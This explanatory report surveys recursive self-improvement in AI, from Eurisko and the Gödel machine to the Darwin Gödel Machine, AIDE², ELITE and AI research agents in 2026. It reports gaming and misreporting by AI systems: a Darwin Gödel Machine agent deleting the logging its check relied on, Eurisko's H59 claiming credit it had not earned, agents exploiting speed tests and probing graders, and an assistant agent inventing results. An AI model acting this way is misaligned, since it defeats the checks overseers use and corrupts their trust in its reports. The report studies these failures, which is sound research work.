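The loop's contribution to Gemini 4 is less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited part of the model's improvement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier, and that he did not explain how Google applies recursive self-improvement. Without a figure like the 1% for the kernel, the calculation can't be repeated for Gemini 4.

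### How much of AI development has an evaluator

AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve show that program writing can be run as a game when a fast and reliable evaluator exists. Some parts of AI development have such an evaluator. The clearest case is making an existing calculation faster, because a timer measures the gain and a comparison with the old code catches most mistakes. *EvoEngineer* (2025) applied a similar search to 91 kernels for graphics processors and sped them up by a median factor of 2.72. If Google had sped up the kernel that took 5.3% of its training time by the same factor, training time would have fallen by about 3.4%.

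Even here, the evaluator may need human help. AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code to make a kernel that runs trained models 32% faster. The evaluator tested each candidate on random inputs, but human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

A learning system can also have a good evaluator if it trains quickly and a computer can check its answers. In one project, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The share of problems for which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. Physical laws and equipment limits determine whether a plan works, so no person has to judge it.

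A large language model is a much harder case, because a search that needs thousands of candidates can't train a new Gemini for each one. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating each candidate. AlphaZero's chess training, which is small by current standards, took about 45,600 chip-hours, or some 450 times as much.

Researchers can train small models instead, and AI agents now do some of this work. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and use it to test hypotheses, train trial models and assess the results. An evaluator that uses small models needs less computing power but is less reliable, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes Dream-RSI, a Google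 DeepMind system that builds simulators from the records of earlier searches, so that agents can try out thousands of search strategies without repeating the experiments. Such a simulator is less trustworthy the more a strategy differs from those in the records.

Many other decisions about a language model, such as how cautious or frank it should be, have no exact score. Somebody has to invent one, and this can be slow even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* likewise tells customers to supply the measures of success, along with working code. AI systems may take over the work of designing these measures too, but designing useful evaluations was among the tasks that models did worst in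 METR's tests of November 2026.

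## Programs that rewrite themselves: Eurisko, the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it doesn't edit its own code. A system that does edit itself needs a good rule for deciding which changes to keep, because the changed program will make the next change. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976, kept the changes it rated as useful. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, requires a mathematical proof that a change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, tests each new version of itself on programming tasks.

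### AM and short Lisp programs

Before Eurisko, Lenat built AM (Automated Mathematician), which explored elementary mathematics. AM represented each concept as a short Lisp program. For example, its program for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets too. AM invented concepts by editing such programs. If it replaced "set" with "list", it got a program for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

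AM chose its edits using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. It could not invent new ones, and its edits became less useful as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts, so he first had it edit heuristics the way AM edited concepts. The new heuristics were almost always useless or harmful.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat concluded that AM had been lucky to work in mathematics. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so a short piece of Lisp often defines a meaningful mathematical idea, and a small edit often turns it into another. Lisp has no such relationship with rules of thumb. Lenat later developed this explanation with John Seely Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, likewise concluded that a discovery program needs a language whose form closely matches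 its meaning.

This is the problem of near misses again, and it makes small edits to ordinary code a poor way to search for better code. AM avoided it only while its programs were very short and about mathematics.

### Heuristics as editable objects

At first each heuristic had one block of Lisp for its condition and another for its action, and some blocks were more than a page long. Lenat's solution was to divide this code among dozens of labeled fields, called *slots*. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another a more careful test, and others held the different kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko also invented new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

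Every heuristic had a slot called Worth, with a value from 0 to 1,000 that depended on how useful the heuristic had been. Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with higher values. It stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, so it could apply them to other heuristics.

In one case, a heuristic recommended generalizing any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko took such a rule, H12, and changed "and" to "or" in its quick test. The new version passed the test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. After trying them out, it kept one, which prohibited this kind of edit, and a variant of another, so it became slightly better at editing itself.

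### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for the wargame Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules were more than a hundred pages long, and players had to choose about 50 features for each ship. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into design rules. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

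Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmored ships.

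Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for these wins and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Every morning he looked through the night's results, deleted heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. Whether a change was kept therefore depended partly on Eurisko's rating and partly on Lenat's opinion.

The simulated battles also gave Eurisko a reliable evaluator for its fleets, and Eurisko found loopholes in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Such tricks helped it win the tournament but would be useless in a real fleet.

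### A heuristic that took credit

Eurisko had no comparable evaluator for its heuristics. One of the first it wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers without having contributed anything to the conjecture.

This was hard to prevent because heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

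Eurisko could also rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, but this always caused bugs. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it found 11 valuable new heuristics, though no powerful ones specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suspected that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly. Eurisko learned some lessons about how to edit heuristics, but it relied on Lenat to reject bad ideas. Its results are therefore weak evidence that a program could keep improving itself alone.

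### How the Gödel machine accepts a change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would never accept a change like H59, provided its goal and assumptions were right. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) describes the design. The machine starts with some program for solving problems, together with:

- axioms, or basic assumptions, that describe its hardware, its own software and what it knows about its environment
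- a *utility function*, which gives a number for how well things go, such as the total reward the machine will receive
- a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would be useful.

The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. It does so once it proves that

expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps searching

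The right-hand side includes the chance of finding something better later. Suppose rewrite A would save 10 hours of computing but delete the proof searcher, and one more hour of searching would find rewrite B, which saves 50 hours. Waiting would save a net 49 hours, so the machine could not prove that it should switch to A. *Gödel Machines* calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal because the machine can't accept a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting would be better.

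This optimality depends on the axioms being true and the utility function representing what people want, and it applies only to improvements the machine can prove. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That is reasonable if people also have to prove that a rewrite is useful. But programmers often improve software by trying a change and keeping it if it works, and the Gödel machine can't accept a change on that basis.

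### Why the Gödel machine has had little practical use

The first obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find proofs. The proof searcher can use a version of Levin's universal search, which needs roughly twice as much computation for every extra bit of the program it has to find. Language models now write long proofs much more efficiently, as Claude did for 123 software libraries, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2003.

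The second obstacle is that nobody has suitable axioms. Claude's proofs that programs would not crash relied on the code and a model of the processor. Whether a change makes an AI agent more useful also depends on how its language model will respond and which tasks people will give it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent on one project and confuse it on another, and says that in practice it is impossible to prove most changes beneficial. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived.

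*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general rule for accepting changes can always reach a decision while accepting every change that improves the program and no others. As with the halting problem, any such rule would fail on a program that runs the rule on itself, then performs badly if the rule accepts it and well if the rule rejects it.

The result still holds if the rule makes random choices with a limited chance of error. It no longer holds if there is a known, finite number of proposals and a limit on how long each evaluation runs, because the system can then check every proposal, but this guarantees only the best score on that limited evaluation. The Gödel machine avoids accepting bad changes but misses good ones that it can't prove are good. A system that relies on tests can accept many more changes, including some that only look good on the tests.

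### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, the code that gives a language model its prompts and tools. Its first version used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this version, and repeats four steps:

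1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in total. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

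The preference for agents with few children stops one successful agent from producing nearly all the others. To simplify, suppose an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets 50/10 = 5, while one that scores 30% and has one child gets 30/2 = 15. The DGM would pick the second agent three times as often as the first.

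Keeping weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, the test based on real bug reports, scored worse than their parents. A system that always kept the higher scorer would have discarded both.

### What the DGM achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The Polyglot scores came from the same 50 tasks the DGM used to compare agents, which favors agents that happened to do well on those tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

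The DGM made ordinary but useful improvements to its own code. It added the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace one piece of text without rewriting the file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. These improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original.

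Zhang and colleagues ran two controls, and the full DGM beat each of them on both benchmarks. In one, the original agent made all the edits, even after better agents appeared. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, which suggests that the full DGM became better at improving itself, at least for programming. The other control had no archive, and the system always edited its latest working version. A bad edit then made later improvements harder.

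These results depend on an overlap between what the tests measure and what self-improvement requires. The DGM improves itself by editing code, and its tests measure how well it edits code. If the tests measured poetry, a version that scored higher would not necessarily be better at editing code. Parts of the DGM also stayed fixed, including the rules for choosing parents and the procedure for turning test results into a proposed feature.

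### An agent that disabled its own check

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the DGM to reduce a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. The check for this fault relied on markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, so the check could no longer detect false claims and gave the agent a perfect score.

This closely resembles the case of H59 more than 40 years earlier, because in both cases the system could change the information that determined its score. Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's code helps, as Lenat's protected section did, but only if the information the evaluator receives is also protected.

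*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents that write their own tests could improve their test results without getting better at the actual task. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping easy tests they could still pass.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a high score will also produce good successors. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates how good an agent's successors will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that it does this by combining the results of all the agent's descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% but its descendants average 40%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants average 55%. The HGM would rate B higher for further development. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another approach,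 Live-SWE-agent, which improves its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit the procedure for proposing changes, which was fixed in the DGM. They also tested how well an agent could improve other agents, giving it 50 attempts to produce a better grader of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems without letting it change itself. The original agent typically achieved no gain. Agents that had first improved themselves on two other tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, typically raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to those two tasks showed no such ability.

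This is good evidence that a system can become better at improving agents and the skill can carry over to a new subject. The agents had added useful features, such as a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked. However, the first grading agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. A grader designed by people scored 0.67.

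The advantage also shrank in a longer experiment, in which agents kept changing themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on research and programming tasks with a fixed budget and receives one set of scores. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on hidden data.

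In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted 7. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

The final agent cheated less often than the starting agent, although no one had selected for this. The researchers asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains survived in real training programs. The starting agent exploited the speed test in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the engineers' agent in 15 (39%). The difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent is too small to show much. The drop from the starting agent to the final one is more convincing, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused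 it.

Although the researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, the engineers' agent, rather than the improved agents, made all the rewrites in the main run. To test whether an improved agent was also a better editor, the researchers ran what they call an *ignition test*. They took an agent from the middle of the run and had either that agent or the engineers' agent improve it further. Each editor had three runs of 50 steps.

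The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the engineers' agent in about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the improved agent was faster. They considered further runs too expensive. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but it is unclear whether that agent is better at improving research agents.

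### What it costs to test a change

Testing a change can take far more computation than devising it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports one run in which a system used about 15,000 tokens to devise an improvement and 45 million, or 3,000 times as many, to evaluate it. The ratio will vary from system to system. But where testing uses this much of the computation, a system can't become much faster just by devising changes with fewer tokens. It has to make better proposals, so that it wastes fewer tests, or find ways to test them with less computation. In the main run of AIDE², 92 of the 99 proposals led to no accepted change.

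*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that modifies a coding agent without testing how well it solves programming tasks. ELITE makes seven different changes to copies of the same agent. A language model then reviews a summary of each working version, reads the full code of a few, decides which ideas work well together and builds them into one new agent. Simple automatic checks make sure that the agent runs and can use its tools.

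The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting scaffold for all three. The DGM and HGM could use results from the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their changes. SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot were new to all three systems.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
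| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task attempts used for testing | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Tokens used | – | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 80 million |
| Hours | – | 43 | 16 | 5 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two systems on the tasks they had practiced on, and did better on new ones. The DGM gained 26.7 points on its practice tasks and nothing on the new ones, so it had probably adapted to those practice tasks in particular. A variant of ELITE that tested its seven agents and kept the best one showed a similar pattern, scoring 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62% on Polyglot, which was lower than the starting agent's score.

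The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DGM. Its reported rate of changes implies that it made about 25 changes in this experiment, while ELITE made about 80. The DGM made 80 in its original run, and its improvements from that run did carry over to a new benchmark.

ELITE still needs some checks. When the researchers removed the automatic ones, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the checks, one of the first seven agents solved only 3.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and two of the five accepted updates in that run made the agent worse. The researchers discovered this afterwards by running the tests that ELITE had skipped.

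In a way, ELITE returns to Eurisko's reliance on the system's own judgment. A modern language model's judgment of code is much better than a Worth score, but it can still be wrong. ELITE's gains also showed no sign of accelerating. The first accepted update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. Later gains are harder to make, so ELITE may still have become better at improving itself, but Ren and colleagues did not measure that ability directly.

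### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

The DGM, Hyperagents, AIDE² and ELITE all change the scaffold without changing the model. A scaffold is ordinary code, so people can read a change, test it straight away and undo it if it fails. A better scaffold helps the model use its abilities, for example by showing it the right part of a file or giving it a second attempt, but it doesn't change what the model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

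The scaffold and the model both affect the score. The DGM's original scaffold did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the improved scaffold tripled the newer model's score. The DGM's simple scaffold solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in 2025, and the same kind of scaffold solved 64% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026. The two experiments used different samples of tasks, but the change of model seems to have helped more than the two weeks the DGM spent editing its scaffold.

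A system that only edits its scaffold therefore depends on someone else to supply a better model. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future DGM could rewrite the program that trains its model, but left this out because training is expensive.

### Models that edit their own weights

Developers normally change a model's weights by training. In two papers from November 2026, a model instead wrote the changes itself. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, tools for examining its own weights and its answers to mathematics problems. In a typical edit, the model compares one layer's activity on problems it got right and problems it got wrong, then weakens the pattern linked to wrong answers.

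If *W* is the grid of weights that produces the layer's output, and *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted pattern, the new weights are

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

where α is how much of the pattern to remove. For example, suppose the output is (3, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. The edit halves the part of the output in the direction of *u*, giving (1.5, 4), and leaves the rest alone.

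In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight possible edits. The system tested each edit on 500 problems hidden from the model, with four answers per problem, and adopted the best edit if it improved the score. The edited model then wrote the next round of edits. The first four rounds gained 24, 10, 2 and 14 correct answers out of 2,000, and the fifth gained none.

Some of these gains may be luck. If eight edits had only random effects, each would have about an even chance of improving the score, and at least one would do so more than 99% of the time. A separate set of 500 problems, which had no influence on the choice of edits, gives a fairer measure. Accuracy there rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. An edited model did make further edits to itself, but the gains were small and the largest came from the original model.

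Fan, He and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights wrote an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least some of the gain came from finishing more answers within the length limit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model solved it.

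Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew all of its edits, and the 9-billion one reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Each session started from the original weights, so no edited model wrote the next edit. The experiment showed that a model can improve itself by changing its weights, but did not test whether the improved model was better at making such changes.

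## AI agents set to do AI research: four experiments of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² worked towards scores that people had set. People who do AI research often have to decide what to measure, and sometimes whether a problem is worth working on. Four experiments reported in 2026 gave AI agents different amounts of this freedom. The best agents matched or beat skilled researchers when people chose the problem and the score. Agents given only a research question handled the engineering well but wrote papers that experts firmly rejected.

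### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the faster program must still pass the original correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

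If the original program took an hour, the researcher's version would take 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 69 seconds. As with AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, a timer measures progress, and people have already decided everything except the code.

The test compares models fairly because they all start from the same program. It is less useful for comparing them with people, since the human figure is the time needed to reach a fourfold speedup, and a researcher given a week might get much further. Anthropic's account omits the number of runs behind the averages and what those runs cost. Anthropic also warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting program was.

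### Can a weak model teach a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents also had to come up with the methods. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. A good training method helps the strong model do better than its teacher.

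Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here *w* is the weak model's performance, *s* is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, and *c* is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

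The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong model had 4 billion weights and the weak one half a billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

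Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. That alone recovered 68% of the gap.

The comparison with the two researchers is biased toward the agents. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and could try anything. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would also put in only 112 hours.

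People chose the problem and the score, and also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much each training example counts. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas, but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, or a little under 69%. Agents given detailed instructions in the form of a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could test an idea in a small experiment before committing to it.

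The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some cheated by changing their answer to one test question and submitting again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. On a task of judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs to find out, which bypassed the weak teacher. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. They disqualified the cheating they detected, but the methods still needed testing on new data.

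The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. The test covered only one simple version of a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but there is no good evidence yet that the agents' discoveries help with a full-sized model.

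In the August paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten measurable faults to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted. Anthropic notes that such tests only approximate real-world misbehavior, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

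### How TasteVal measures research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. AI experiments use a lot of expensive computing, so a researcher with better taste can make the same progress with less. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results when somebody else has chosen the problem.

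The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This setup was meant to separate taste from programming skill. Human experts used the same coding model to carry out their experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

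The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one as an example. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the chosen text, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The web pages contain 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating each of its pages four or five times. That might help with Zulu or waste tokens that another language could use, and each experiment to test it uses some of the 40 hours.

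Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. The model's *compute multiplier* is the expert's amount divided by the model's. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts', most of which was pay.

Opus 5.5's multiplier is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and results varied widely between them. The model made six attempts at each of seven tasks and refused the eighth. The human baseline was demanding, however. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per task, and compared the model's average with the best expert attempt. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5.5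 beats an expert who can.

The final scores were much closer. Opus 5.5 improved on a simple starting solution by 14% more than the best experts did. Progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt, so a small lead in the score can represent a large saving in computing. The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

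Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the research literature. Most used or combined known techniques, some modified a known technique, and none included a completely new component. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs. If it varied by 0.02, for example, they would ignore a gain of 0.01 from a single run. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether a gain was real.

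A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. They estimate that models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score will match the previous one and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

TasteVal doesn't test how well agents choose problems, and its tasks are much easier to score than most research. Scoring typically takes less than 10 minutes and gives nearly the same result each time. One chip is also far less computing power than companies use to develop a leading model.

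The choice of research problem is hard to score. Anthropic's TASTE test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Even people agree with these answers only about 77% of the time. The preferred proposal might also turn out worse in practice, and TASTE cannot detect this.

### Next steps in 129 research sessions

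Anthropic has also tested how well models choose the next step partway through an investigation. It looked through its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It then gave several Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

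Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. In those cases, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the decisions where the researchers were about to take a detour and 20% of the others. It would win more than half of all decisions only if the researchers were about to take a detour in at least 68% of them, which seems unlikely.

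The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same decisions. It suggests that Claude is getting better at spotting a poor direction before people have followed it. The judge was also Claude and might have favored its own kind of answer, but the low score on the other 127 moments suggests that it did not do so automatically.

### Two unpublished papers

An agent that writes a whole research paper has to make many more decisions. An early milestone was AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

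Acceptance is weak evidence of good research because peer review involves a lot of luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three poor papers gets in.

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the main question from an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question. Having people choose the question also makes a failure easier to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that takes research directions from scientists, points out that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor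 execution or both.

The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether researchers can divide a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The second was about how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the use of language models and a separate budget for computing.

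The authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 of the study's collaborators had thought an agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

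The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the authors said they resembled their own early approaches. The agent working on personality made a small discovery that interested the authors. When it trained a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers, the model did not start misbehaving more generally. The agents struggled when their main ideas failed and they needed better ones.

Both agents committed to a direction too early. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. The alarm agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal signals were no help in building the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because failing with a few signals doesn't show that no signal would work.

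Each agent had a $3,000 budget for language models and could check how much was left, but the personality agent spent just over a third of it and the alarm agent about 40%. Both also forgot instructions as the work went on. Their papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were not good enough. They had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It also noticed some of the flaws that the experts later criticized. For example, the personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model that had only picked up more cheerful vocabulary would seem to have a more cheerful personality. David Africa, who graded the paper, called the measure potentially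 circular, and the agent raised a similar objection in its final review of its own work. The agents usually responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments or start again.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make the papers more impressive. Five times, an assistant agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught every error.

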